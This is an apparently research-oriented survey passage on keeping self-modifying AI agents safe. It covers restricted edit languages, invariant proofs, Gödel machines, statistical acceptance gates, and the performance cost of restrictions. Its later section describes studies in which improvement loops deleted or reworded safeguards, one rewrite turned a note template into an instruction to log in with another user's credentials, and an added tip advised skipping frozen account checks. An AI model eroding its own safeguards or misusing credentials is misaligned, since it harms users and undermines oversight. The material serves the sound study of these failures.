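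### What a restricted edit language removes

The impossibility proof requires a candidate that the proposer can write and that can run the gate. A restricted edit language might prevent the proposer from writing such a candidate, or prevent the candidate from running the gate. Moser and colleagues mention restricted update languages as a possible way to restore guarantees but leave open which restrictions would work. The claim that an edit language can fall outside their theorem is therefore a deduction from the proof and needs testing.

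For the four-settings agent without its hint, a gate can always stop and never be wrong. With the log fixed on, the agent has 48 configurations, and no setting makes it run the gate and do the opposite of what the gate decides. The gate can look up the right decision in a table with 2,304 entries, one for each pair of current and proposed configurations, although someone still has to work out the entries.

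Even a finite language fails if the agent can consult the gate by other means. Suppose the harness shows the agent the gate's verdict on its configuration, and in one configuration the agent works well only if the verdict was "reject". Any table the designer installs will be wrong about that configuration. Hiding the verdict completely is difficult, because an agent that is doing real work can infer that the gate accepted it.

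A tiny edit language can also be as powerful as an unrestricted one. If the agent can edit only one whole number, but the harness decodes that number into a program and runs it, the language can express any program, including $q$, because every program corresponds to some number. The hint is similarly powerful if the agent has a shell, because it can contain instructions for the model to write and run any program, including a copy of the gate. A designer therefore has to analyse the edit language together with the fixed code that interprets it.

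Some questions about grammars are undecidable even without loops, so excluding $q$ is not always enough, and the deduction holds only in a weaker form. The theorem may not apply to a restricted language, but the designer still has to show for each language that a correct gate exists.

Evaluating each change cannot replace restricting which changes the edit language allows. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an idealised program that can change any part of itself, and proves that it can reach any source code through some finite series of changes. An evaluator influences which series the program follows, but the edit language still allows all the others.

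### Proving one fact about every change

An invariant lets the designer avoid judging changes one by one. Write $I(A)$ for "version $A$ has property $I$". If

$$I(A_0) \quad\text{and}\quad I(A) \Rightarrow I(e(A)) \text{ for every version } A \text{ and permitted change } e,$$

then every later version has the property. The first version has it, so the second does, so the third does, and so on without end. The proof about the time limit used the same kind of induction on the parts of an expression.

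*Sockeye* (2025), which describes a tool for finding security holes in hardware configurations, divides such a proof into three checks. The invariant must hold at the start, every step must preserve it, and it must imply the security property that the designer wants. For the four-settings agent and the invariant "the log is on", the checks go as follows:

- The log is on at the start.
- One command sets the retries and another sets the tools. Neither affects the log, so both preserve the invariant. A command that edits the hint would preserve it too.
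- The invariant implies that the log records every tool call, though a hint can still make the entries uninformative.

The second check has to cover every version that satisfies the invariant, not just those seen in a test. Suppose the designer wants at most 5 retries, but the command adds 1 to the current number instead of setting it. Starting from 2, the agent can use the command three times safely, but the fourth use gives 6. A test with three changes would miss this, while the induction fails because the command can raise the permitted value 5 to 6, which exceeds the limit.

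The argument also depends on the edit language and its interpreter staying the same, because an agent that can add commands could add one that turns off the log. The designer could strengthen the invariant to "the log is on and no command can turn it off", and allow only new commands that preserve it. Whatever checks the new commands then needs the same protection. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* describes this regress for its own safeguard and does not claim to solve it fully.

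Researchers have begun to apply such proofs to language-model agents. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) proves that a five-part security condition still holds after any finite series of permitted operations on a running agent. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that if a well-typed agent program starts in a state that obeys the rules of its domain, every state it can reach also obeys them.

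An edit language that preserves the invariant can guarantee it over a long series of changes, even if the system's behaviour never stops changing. For example, an agent can switch between two and three retries every night while its log stays on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that lasting guarantees of this kind are impossible unless the behaviour stops changing. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its safety status will stay the same after the next change. But his theorem assumes that the change makes at least one safe program unsafe, and an edit language that preserves the invariant rules out such changes.

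### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine takes the opposite approach. It can express any change to its software but makes a change only after proving that it is beneficial. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives the machine a problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected total of future rewards. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

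$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the current program and go on searching}).$$

The right-hand side accounts for every better program the search might find later. The machine therefore does not adopt a small improvement if waiting for a larger one would be worth more. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that, if the axioms are consistent, each change is globally optimal, meaning that making it now has higher utility than waiting for any alternative.

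A Gödel machine may replace its entire program, including the proof searcher. An invariant argument would not work here, because it requires the rules for changes to stay fixed. The Gödel machine can allow such a replacement because the proof must also cover the replacement's effects on all later changes.

The machine has to ignore changes it cannot prove are improvements. Moser and colleagues show that any gate that demands proofs in a fixed system misses infinitely many real improvements, because a computer can list everything that has a proof by trying all possible proofs in turn, but no computer can list all the real improvements. Showing that a candidate is better can require showing that the current agent would run forever, which no general method can do. Schmidhuber considers Rice's theorem largely irrelevant in practice, because it concerns infinite domains and a machine with a limited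 lifetime meets only a limited number of events.

The more serious safety problem is that the proof is only about utility. Suppose the four-settings agent were a Gödel machine whose utility function counted solved tasks and subtracted computing time. Logging takes time and solves no tasks, so the machine could probably prove that it should turn off the log. An edit language with no command for changing the log prevents this, whatever the utility function. The proofs also rely on the machine's axioms about the environment. If those are false, the machine can prove that a harmful change is beneficial.

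### Spreading the risk over many tests

Most self-improving agents rely on statistical tests, which sometimes accept a useless change by chance. If each test has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, a gate that sees 14 useless candidates will more likely than not accept at least one. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give the whole series an error budget $\delta$ and allow the $k$th test an error rate of

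$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

With an error budget of 5 per cent, the first test gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 and the third 0.42. The shares never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many tests there are, so the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5 per cent. The guarantee holds only if each test is valid for the candidate it examines and the agent cannot alter the tests, the data or the record of the budget. Sengupta's certificates build on this work.

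Wu and colleagues tested the method on a numerical problem with known answers. A gate that adopted any change that did better on eight examples accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs, while the gate with a budget never did. The budget also raised the final success rate from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A gate that allowed every test a 5 per cent error rate did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations, so the experiment does not show that the budget itself was necessary.

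As the allowance shrinks, the gate misses more real improvements. In one calculation, a test had a 28.7 per cent chance of detecting a small improvement at an error rate of 5 per cent, but only a 4.6 per cent chance at the rate allowed for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues also prove that the expected number of changes the gate ever accepts is finite if there is a fixed limit on the strength of the evidence from each test.

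*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar budget to harness changes, which often fix some tasks and break others. Suppose an agent fails 30 per cent of its tasks, and a change may shift its performance on the rest by up to 5 percentage points on average. This could lower overall performance by 3.5 points, so the gate requires the change to add more than 3.5 points overall through gains on the failed tasks, or almost 12 points per failed task on average. If the error allowances add up to a small total, the guaranteed gains from successive changes add up too. This holds only if the kinds of task stay the same and the gate uses fresh test data after each change. An agent close to perfect has too few failures left to meet the requirement, so the gate eventually rejects even real improvements.

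### When safe and unsafe changes look alike

Scrivens asks what a gate can achieve when the danger is an unsafe change instead of a useless one. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe proposal at step $n$, and $\text{TPR}_n$ the chance that it accepts a safe one. He requires

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \text{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

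The first condition means the expected number of unsafe changes the gate ever accepts is finite, though not necessarily zero. The second means the gate does not effectively stop accepting safe changes.

Scrivens proves that a gate cannot meet both conditions if it classifies changes by measured features, safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features, and $\delta_n$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1. Because of the overlap, a gate that accepts fewer unsafe changes also rejects more safe ones. For a few schedules that shrink more slowly, such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, a gate can in principle meet both conditions.

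The effect is large even over a finite series. Suppose the gate receives one score for each change, and the scores for safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the error rates may add up to 1 over a million steps, an even split allows an error rate of one in a million at each step. The best possible gate then has a probability of about 0.000087 of accepting a safe change, so it would accept about 87 changes even if all million proposals were safe. A gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe would accept 500,000 if it could prove half of them safe.

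Scrivens's example of such a gate works on weights. If a verified version has a safety margin $m$, and moving the weights by one unit of distance can reduce the margin by at most $L$, then every version closer than $m/L$ is safe. He tried this on a small language model, GPT-2, and counted a version as safe if a standard measure of its prediction error stayed below twice the original value. All 50 random changes within the permitted distance passed. But he capped that distance at 2.53, while the formula gives about 97 for the figures he reports, so the test provides little evidence about whether the formula is right. His count of accepted changes doesn't measure how much they help. The accepted changes all stay close to one verified version, and moving further away requires verifying a new one.

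Scrivens notes that his impossibility result does not apply if the system restricts changes to a verified region before they reach the gate. A sound edit language does this for the class of changes it excludes, so for that class $\delta_n$ is zero at every step even if the gate accepts everything. The language can still express hints that make the log useless. These can look much like harmless hints, so the overlap between the two remains a problem for a gate that judges hints by their features.

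### Keeping the agent able to learn

In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin study whether an agent that keeps changing can still learn reliably from a limited number of examples. They measure the flexibility of a family of predictors by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label with every possible combination of yes and no. When a family is very flexible, a predictor from it can fit a small sample perfectly and still be wrong about other examples.

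Suppose the agent classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so it can give two points any labels but cannot label three points yes, no, yes. With degree $d$, the VC dimension is $d+1$. If the agent can raise the degree whenever this improves its score, the dimension can grow without limit, even though every step may look sensible.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that the agent keeps a learning guarantee for every possible source of data if and only if the set of all predictors it can reach has finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough, because an agent could have only one predictor available at each step, giving a VC dimension of zero, and still be able to reach a different predictor for every possible labelling.

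One proposed gate accepts a new version only if it meets two requirements. It must reduce the error on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must belong to a family of predictors whose dimension the designer limited before seeing those data. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a fixed amount, which limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30 per cent, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10 per cent, and each change must reduce the error by at least 2 points, the gate can accept at most ten changes. An agent can therefore satisfy Scrivens's demand for endlessly many accepted changes only if the benefits of those changes become arbitrarily small or the agent's goal changes. The proof assumes that all the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, which is unrealistic for an agent whose actions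 affect the data it sees.

The ability to learn matters for safety because people correct an agent by giving it examples and feedback. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a self-modifying system should stay "teachable", meaning that it can still learn from corrections after any series of permitted changes. Limiting the VC dimension helps keep a system teachable, but it does not rule out harmful behaviour.

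The four-settings agent shows the difference. Suppose it answers yes-or-no questions, and each configuration always gives the same answer to the same question. Labelling $d$ points in every possible way takes at least $2^d$ predictors, so the agent's 48 configurations have a VC dimension of at most 5. Suppose the agent may also add a hint of twenty lower-case letters and spaces, where the permitted hints include "run it in one script". This raises the limit only to 100, still small enough for the agent to learn from a moderate amount of data.

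## What restriction costs in performance

A restriction on self-modification can lower performance by excluding a useful change, as when the four-settings agent loses the combination of shell and browser. It can also lower performance by allowing every part of a useful change but stopping the proposer from making the parts together, so that the search never reaches the full change. A restriction can raise performance if it removes mostly useless changes, because the remaining useful ones become easier to find.

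### Fewer edits, but a larger share of good ones

Suppose there are a million possible edits to an agent and 100 of them are good. A proposer that picks edits at random needs 10,000 attempts on average to find a good one. If a restricted edit language can express only 10,000 of the edits, including 20 of the good ones, the average falls to 500, even though the restriction removes 80 good edits.

Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how many attempts the operator can make. With 500 attempts, it raises the chance of finding a good edit from 5 to 63 per cent. With a million attempts, the unrestricted search would probably find the best edit, while the restricted search may be unable to. If the 20 remaining good edits are a random selection from the original 100, there is an 80 per cent chance that the restriction has excluded the best one.

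The price of testing agents favours restriction. *AgentSquare* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of testing one simple agent on a set of household tasks at about 60 dollars. At that price, 500 tests would cost 30,000 dollars and 10,000 would cost 600,000 dollars.

However, language models do not pick edits at random, so the share of good edits should be measured among those the proposer writes. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of the Darwin Gödel Machine's attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent when each agent edited itself, and 33 per cent did when the initial agent did all the editing. A restriction that prevented only broken agents could therefore at most roughly double the number of working agents per attempt in the first case and triple it in the second. Many working agents are no better than their parents, so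 the share of improvements is lower and leaves more room for gains.

The better a proposer already is at avoiding useless edits, the less it gains from a restriction that removes them, but it still loses the good edits that the restriction excludes. This is a reason to expect restrictions to reduce performance more as proposers become more capable.

### Changes that work only together

Suppose a shopping agent keeps buying shoes without choosing a size. The repair needs one piece of code that records whether the agent has chosen a size, and another that reads this record and blocks the purchase if no size has been chosen. Neither piece helps on its own. If each edit may change only one piece of code, and the gate accepts only edits that raise the score, the gate will reject whichever piece comes first. The search therefore cannot reach the repaired agent, even though the edit language can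 express both pieces.

The value of joint edits depends on the proposer. If it has a 1 in 100 chance of writing each of the two pieces, and writes them independently, it needs about 10,000 attempts to produce both in the same edit. A proposer that can identify why the purchase failed may write both on the first attempt.

A more tolerant gate can also solve the problem. If the gate kept edits that didn't change the score, the proposer would need only about 150 attempts to collect the two pieces one at a time. The Darwin Gödel Machine does something similar by keeping working agents even if they score worse than their parents. But a more tolerant gate also keeps harmful edits whose effects do not show up in the score.

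### The HookEvo experiment

In *HookEvo*, Huang, Mao and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about proposers of different ability. They left a small model, Qwen3-4B, unchanged and had a stronger model improve the harness around it. The harness runs added pieces of code, called handlers, when it assembles the next prompt, just before a tool call, and when a tool returns a result.

In each round, the proposer read records of successful and failed tasks and wrote one edit. The gate ran the old and new harnesses on the same tasks. It kept the new harness if the training score was higher and the new harness's handlers had produced different output in at least one run. If there was a separate validation set, the new harness also had to score at least as well on it.

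The experiment crossed three proposers, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol, with three edit languages:

- Text edits could change only the written instructions.
- Single-component edits could replace the instructions, a memory, a check on actions or the code that explains tool results, but only one of these at a time.
- Joint edits could change the instructions alone, or the instructions together with any number of handlers that share a memory during a task.

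The table shows the percentage of test tasks that the small model solved with each resulting harness:

| Proposer | Edits | Household | Database | Shopping | Shell | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Text | 23.9 | 53.0 | 32.3 | 34.3 | 35.9 |
| Luna | Single-component | 14.1 | 54.6 | 31.3 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| Luna | Joint | 48.6 | 57.0 | 30.7 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| Terra | Text | 26.9 | 53.8 | 30.5 | 39.6 | 37.7 |
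| Terra | Single-component | 30.0 | 53.8 | 29.3 | 33.6 | 36.7 |
| Terra | Joint | 52.9 | 54.0 | 32.8 | 34.0 | 43.4 |
| Sol | Text | 27.2 | 52.9 | 34.3 | 37.7 | 38.0 |
| Sol | Single-component | 33.3 | 53.6 | 37.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| Sol | Joint | 95.4 | 70.6 | 48.2 | 41.7 | 64.0 |

The three proposers score within about two points of each other with text edits alone, but Sol leads by more than 20 points with joint edits. Restricting edits to text lowers Sol's score by an average of 25.9 points, compared with 7.2 for Luna and 5.8 for Terra.

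Sol used joint edits to make the agent's next action depend on what had already happened. In the household tasks, Sol's code records what the agent is carrying and where it has searched, and can use this record to stop the agent from walking away without the object it needs. In the database tasks, the harness logs each successful write and uses the log to block duplicate writes and premature answers. In the shopping tasks, it can block a purchase until the agent has selected a required option. Luna's shopping harness was a checklist, and it raised the success rate by 1.2 points over the unimproved model, compared with 18.7 for Sol's.

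The gap between single-component and joint edits could have either of two causes. Huang and colleagues stress that a gate may discard half of a repair before the proposer writes the other half. But their single-component language also gives each component a separate memory. Under this restriction, Sol's household harness had both an inventory and an action check, but the check could not read the inventory and tested only the format of commands. A more tolerant gate would not have helped, because the language could not express a check that used the inventory. An experiment in which the components shared a memory, but each edit could change only one of them, would separate the two causes.

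The claim that restrictions reduce performance more for more capable proposers is based almost entirely on Sol's results. Terra did slightly better than Luna with every edit language, but lost less performance when restricted to text edits. The household tasks also account for much of the effect. Without them, joint edits beat text edits by 11.8 points for Sol and 1.4 for Luna, but did 1.0 point worse for Terra.

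The searches also differed in ways other than the edit language. Some reused the same training tasks in every round, while others rotated through batches. Sol's joint-edit search on the shopping tasks ran for 80 rounds, twice the usual number. Its joint-edit scores are the highest that Huang and colleagues measured on the test tasks, so they somewhat overstate its performance.

The shell tasks show how much such differences can matter. Sol's best harness on the shell tasks contains only written instructions, so text edits alone could have produced it, yet it scored 3.9 points higher than the harness from the text-edit search. The 68-point gap on the household tasks is far too large to explain this way, and Sol's joint-edit search on those tasks used only 20 rounds.

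How much a restriction reduces performance probably also depends on the model inside the harness. Huang and colleagues cite results for an earlier harness, Life-Harness, on the same four sets of tasks. It raised the average score by about 32 points for Qwen3-4B but by only about 4 for GPT-5.5, which already solved 93.6 per cent of the household tasks without it. When an agent improves itself, a stronger model may write better joint edits but also benefit less from them. HookEvo does not test this case, because it uses different models to propose edits and to do the tasks. Huang and colleagues also did not measure safety, so their results don't show whether joint edits led to more harmful changes.

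### Narrower searches that did better

Two systems with more structured search spaces outperformed ADAS, which searches for agents written in unrestricted code. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), which introduced ADAS, had reported that the agents ADAS found consistently outperformed the best hand-designed ones.

AgentSquare divides an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory. Shang and colleagues took modules from 16 published agents and gave them matching inputs and outputs, so that they could combine them in 1,050 ways. All of these combinations are also possible in ADAS. The table shows average scores on six sets of tasks with GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1:

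| Search | Average score |
|---|---|
| ADAS | 0.539 |
| Random combinations of existing modules | 0.586 |
| AgentSquare with existing modules only | 0.607 |
| AgentSquare with newly written modules | 0.643 |

Even random combinations of existing modules beat ADAS on average, and on four of the six sets of tasks. But AgentSquare did best when it could also write new modules in code, so limiting it to existing modules had excluded something useful. Shang and colleagues gave the methods the same number of rounds and note that ADAS might find better agents with more.

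The other system, AFlow, fixes the model, its randomness setting and its output format. It also supplies ready-made operations, such as combining several answers to the same question. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang et al., 2024) reports an average score of 80.3 on six benchmarks, against 67.2 for ADAS. The same model with a plain prompt scored 72.8, higher than the agents that ADAS designed.

The restrictions may not be the reason for AFlow's success. AFlow still connects its operations with ordinary code, so it is less restricted than Yu and colleagues imply. It also searches differently from ADAS, since it can return to a promising earlier version and look up which changes to that version worked. AFlow's developers blame ADAS's poor results on its search method. AFlow did almost as well on school mathematics without the ready-made operations, scoring 93.1 per cent compared with 93.5 with them.

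Unreliable testing can also make an unrestricted search look bad. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, had ADAS and two other methods design agents for competition mathematics. All three methods selected agents that did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The validation sets were so small that the choice of agent depended largely on luck. One of the methods sampled agents independently from a language model and picked the best. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the top 20 per cent of its agents more thoroughly, it found one about as good as a majority vote among ten answers. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites similar evidence that automatic changes to a harness can overfit and fail to beat simple baselines.

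On mathematical problems, Gideoni and colleagues found that the choice of search space mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where lower scores are better, three methods all reached 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482 on the same budget. The new version was also easier to search, so a larger space is not necessarily more difficult.

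### Evidence from neural architecture search

Neural architecture search, which automates the design of a neural network's structure, offers better evidence about search spaces because researchers can train hundreds of randomly chosen networks and see how many are good. In *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019), one space contained networks with shortcut connections between layers, and more than 80 per cent of them had an error below 8 per cent. In a space of plainer networks, only about 15 per cent did as well, and random search took longer to find good ones.

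Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, used such measurements to narrow a space step by step. At each step they briefly trained 500 random networks and compared their errors with those from the previous space. Making the four stages of a network share two of their settings reduced the number of designs from about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, with almost no effect on the errors. Requiring each stage to be at least as wide as the one before improved the results substantially. The final space had about 3 × 10⁸ designs. Its average error was lower, and its best models were just as good. Trying about 32 random designs was enough to find a good network.

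"Best" here means the best in the sample. If one design in a million is exceptional, a sample of 500 will almost certainly miss it, so the method cannot show whether a restriction has excluded that design.

*Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (Schrodi, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which restricting the search space did reduce performance. The researchers took a well-known space of about 15,000 networks and wrote a grammar that generates about 10⁴⁴⁶, including all of the originals. After testing only 100 networks from the larger space, they found some better than the best in the smaller one. On the hardest of three image datasets, the error was 48.2 per cent, compared with 53.2 per cent for the best earlier result.

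Their search method used the structure of the grammar and did better than common alternatives in the same space. Even in this space, restricting networks to reuse the same building block throughout improved them. Woehrle and Ericsson (2026), in *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations*, similarly searched a very broad space and found capable models for sequences such as text.

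A language model can also design the restricted space. In Jeong, Kim and Kim's *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a model first writes complete networks in free code, then turns the best one into a scaffold with up to 20 slots and up to eight alternatives for each. An ordinary algorithm then searches this space. On a task with tiled images, 160 random tries in this space gave an error of 11.3 per cent, compared with 69.1 per cent for 1,000 random tries in a broad grammar called einspace.

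That comparison favours the slots, because the model had already found a good network to build them around. A fairer test started both searches from the same published network. The search with slots did much better on two of five tasks and slightly worse on the other three, using 160 tries while the other search used 500.

The main lesson for self-modification is limited because researchers chose these restrictions to improve the search, whereas a safety restriction may exclude good and bad edits in any proportion. For example, if the four-settings agent's log does not affect the score, keeping it on removes half of the good configurations and half of the bad ones, so the share of good configurations stays the same.

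### Widening the space in stages

A designer who doesn't know in advance which kinds of edits will be useful can start with a narrow edit language and add to it when progress stops. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model that could edit only certain parts of its harness still improved its results in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but the paper did not compare this with an unrestricted search. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that limiting edits to the task harness makes the search more predictable, while letting the system edit its own improvement procedure may produce better search tools but takes more compute.

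Jeong and colleagues' results support the reverse order, with free design first and a restricted search afterwards. Their model improved its networks quickly and then stalled, and in several cases switching to a search over the slots helped more than giving the model more tries. With a self-modifying agent, this order would also let people inspect one freely written design and its slots before a long unattended search began.

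However, performance depends on the quality of the alternatives in each slot. One weaker model wrote faulty alternatives, and searching them made the network worse on five of six tasks. In another case, every alternative for an important part of the network used the same basic operation, so there was no meaningful choice between them.

Before widening the language, a designer needs evidence that the language is limiting progress, because a plateau could also come from a weak proposer or a noisy gate. Trying a stronger proposer helps identify the cause. In HookEvo, the proposer Sol did hardly better than the others with text edits but far better with joint edits, which suggests that the text restriction was the bottleneck.

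A designer who widens the search space should also check that the proposer will use the added options. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) reports that models writing network designs in unrestricted code tend to repeat patterns from their training data and often fail to produce complex designs that work. Its method therefore changes a tree of existing modules instead of letting the model write the whole program.

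The records of failed tasks may show that a much smaller extension is enough. Sol's shopping harness needed a shared record of selected options and a check that could read it. An edit language could provide both with a fixed list of yes-or-no facts and rules of the form "block this action unless that fact is true". Nobody has measured how much of HookEvo's gain such a language would keep, but it would be far easier to analyse than unrestricted code.

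The designer can measure the benefit of an extension by running the narrow and wide searches in a sandbox with the same proposer, budget, training tasks and gate, then comparing the results on fresh tasks. Small differences in a small test are weak evidence. On 144 tasks, the size of HookEvo's shell test, a success rate of 40 per cent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Gideoni and colleagues recommend using at least 300 test questions (counting repetitions) and reporting 95 per cent confidence intervals. Repeating each search independently several times would also show how much of the difference comes from chance in the search itself.

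A higher score is not evidence that the wider language is still sound. The designer has to repeat the safety argument for the whole language, because a sample of proposals can easily miss rare harmful edits.

The agent should not decide whether to widen its own language. Huang and colleagues plan to test whether a proposer can choose the scope of each edit based on its record of failures. This might make the search more efficient, but the proposer could choose an unsafe scope if one is available. In Yu and colleagues' Harmony Harness, a model also chooses between two limited scopes, and the system uses the stricter one if the model fails to answer.

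## How permitted changes still do harm

Even if an edit language is sound for every class of change its designer listed, the agent can still become dangerous. The harm may come from the wording of a field the agent is allowed to edit, the interaction of two harmless edits, or an unforeseen use of an ordinary operation. A checker may also interpret a change differently from the system that runs it. All of these failures can occur without the harness tampering that Wang, Zhang and Shao counted.

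### Safeguards that hide each other's loss

Many agents keep their safety instructions in the prompt, where the search can edit them. Lin and colleagues warn that a safeguard inside the editable system becomes one more thing to optimise. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measured what happens when several such safeguards protect against the same harm.

Their main tests used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent works for one user and keeps notes of login details. In some tasks, which I will call trap tasks, the notes contain another user's working login. The agent never needs it, so using it counts as misuse. The initial harness has four safeguards:

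- owner labels, which put the owner's name at the start of each note;
- a credential match, which lets the agent use a noted login only if it matches its own user's login on record;
- an account check, which makes the agent confirm after logging in that the account is its user's;
- a warning to use only the user's own credentials and never act on someone else's account.

So and colleagues ran the agent with all 16 combinations of these safeguards. The table shows how often it misused credentials in trap tasks, in per cent of runs, for seven of them:

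| Safeguards kept | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Owner labels only | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| Credential match only | 0.8 | 60.0 |
| Account check only | 41.7 | 40.0 |
| Warning only | 16.7 | 46.7 |
| Account check and warning | 5.8 | 33.3 |
| None | 69.2 | 60.0 |

With DeepSeek, either the owner labels or the credential match is enough on its own to keep misuse low. While one remains, deleting the other has almost no measurable effect. This is what So and colleagues call a masked deletion. It still reduces the harness's margin, which is the smallest number of deletions that would raise misuse above 5 per cent. The full harness has a margin of 2, because deleting both the owner labels and the credential match raises misuse to 5.8 per cent. The account check looks worse than it is, because the scoring counts the check itself as a use of the wrong account.

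So and colleagues then ran 411 improvement loops, some in AppWorld and the rest in a simulated operations service. In 393 of them, each round deleted one randomly chosen safeguard from the harness, and a gate accepted or rejected the shorter version. The gate usually compared the two versions on 40 tasks, about four of which were trap tasks. Masked deletions caused new misuse in 1.6 per cent of trap tasks, so a test with four trap tasks would reveal such a deletion about 6 per cent of the time.

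The simplest gate accepted any candidate that solved more tasks than the current harness. In AppWorld the deletions hardly affected task success, so chance largely determined which ones passed, and this gate accepted 48 per cent of them. Five of its six loops ended above the 5 per cent threshold, four of them with no safeguards left. A gate that required a statistically significant gain accepted only 4 per cent of the deletions, and all six of its harnesses stayed protected. However, it would also have rejected a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points 92 per cent of the time.

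Requiring a statistically significant gain does not protect a safeguard that really does reduce task success. In the operations service, the agent clears out stale entries, and one safeguard makes it ask the owner before deleting anything. When the agent had only three steps per task, the four safeguards together cut DeepSeek's success from 100 to 30 per cent, and 7 of 12 loops lost protection under the significance gate. Testing on more tasks made this worse, because a larger test is better at detecting real gains, and deleting the safeguard did raise success. In a version where asking the owner lowered success by 15 points, all six harnesses stayed protected with 20 tasks per decision, but all six lost protection with 40.

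Another gate tested each candidate directly for misuse in 120 extra runs. It kept all six AppWorld harnesses under the threshold, but five of them ended with a margin of only 1. When So and colleagues replaced DeepSeek with the weaker Qwen3-30B, these six harnesses misused credentials in 21 per cent of runs, compared with 0.4 per cent for those from the significance gate. The table suggests that this happened because Qwen3-30B benefits much more from the owner labels than from the credential match, so the two safeguards were not interchangeable as they had been for DeepSeek.

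This replacement is a harsh test, because Qwen3-30B solved only about 5 per cent of the ordinary tasks, so an operator would have little reason to use it for them. Two stronger models rarely misused credentials with any harness that was still protected under DeepSeek. According to So and colleagues, strong models also avoided several harms without any written safeguard.

### Freezing the safety text

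The obvious remedy is to put the safety text where the proposer can't edit it. In some of the 18 loops where the proposer could rewrite the harness freely, with instructions to make it cheaper to run, So and colleagues tried this. The proposer seldom deleted a safeguard and usually reworded it instead, for example by requiring the account check only when the agent was unsure who owned a note. An agent that had mistaken someone else's login for its user's would skip that check. When this version was the only safeguard, it allowed misuse in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 38 per cent for the original.

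In four of these loops, the system restored the original safety text before testing each candidate, and the text stayed intact in all four. The final harnesses solved 72.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, more than any other free-form group. Their misuse rate was zero under DeepSeek and 1.9 per cent under Qwen3-30B. However, one loop added a tip outside the frozen text advising against "extra profile/account checks", so the prompt contained both the frozen account check and advice to skip it.

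So and colleagues found the same weakness in GEPA, a published method in which a language model rewrites prompts. They ran it unmodified three times, scoring only task success. GEPA could edit the credential rules, the heading above the notes, the template for each note and a list of tips. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had changed the note template, which originally only listed a login, into an instruction to log in with it.

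With DeepSeek, none of the three harnesses misused credentials. With Qwen3-30B, the two harnesses that had the new template misused them in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with 0 of 80 for the original harness. Because the seven incidents involved only four tasks, So and colleagues treat this as a case study. The rewrites also did not clearly improve the agent. The three harnesses solved 35 to 45 per cent of fresh ordinary tasks, and the original solved 40 per cent.

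A language model that judged whether edits weakened a safeguard missed the template. It flagged 17 of GEPA's 45 rewrites of the credential rules, but only two of those relaxed a check, and most of the others made the rules stricter. A gate built on this judge would have blocked mainly safety improvements and accepted the harmful template.

Freezing a single safeguard can be enough when the designer knows which one matters. In the three-step version of the operations service, So and colleagues froze only the instruction to ask the owner. All six loops stayed protected while the search deleted other safeguards that hindered the task, and task success was only 5 percentage points lower than with no freezing. But they had tested every combination, so they knew this safeguard was sufficient alone. For AppWorld, they suggest freezing every instruction about credentials, accounts or identity, wherever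 it appears. That would cover both the tip and the note template, if someone could recognise all such instructions.

A stricter remedy is to replace free text with a menu, as Sengupta's adapter does. Suppose the designer offers three headings, three note templates, and one of five tips or none. The edit language then contains 54 harnesses. Testing each on 30 trap tasks takes 1,620 runs, and repeating the tests with each of the four safeguards removed in turn brings the total to 8,100. This is feasible, since So and colleagues ran more than 40,000 AppWorld trials. The search could no longer produce a template that tells the agent to use a stranger's login, or one that improves on the three offered. The results would still hold only for the model tested.

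### Testing what would be left

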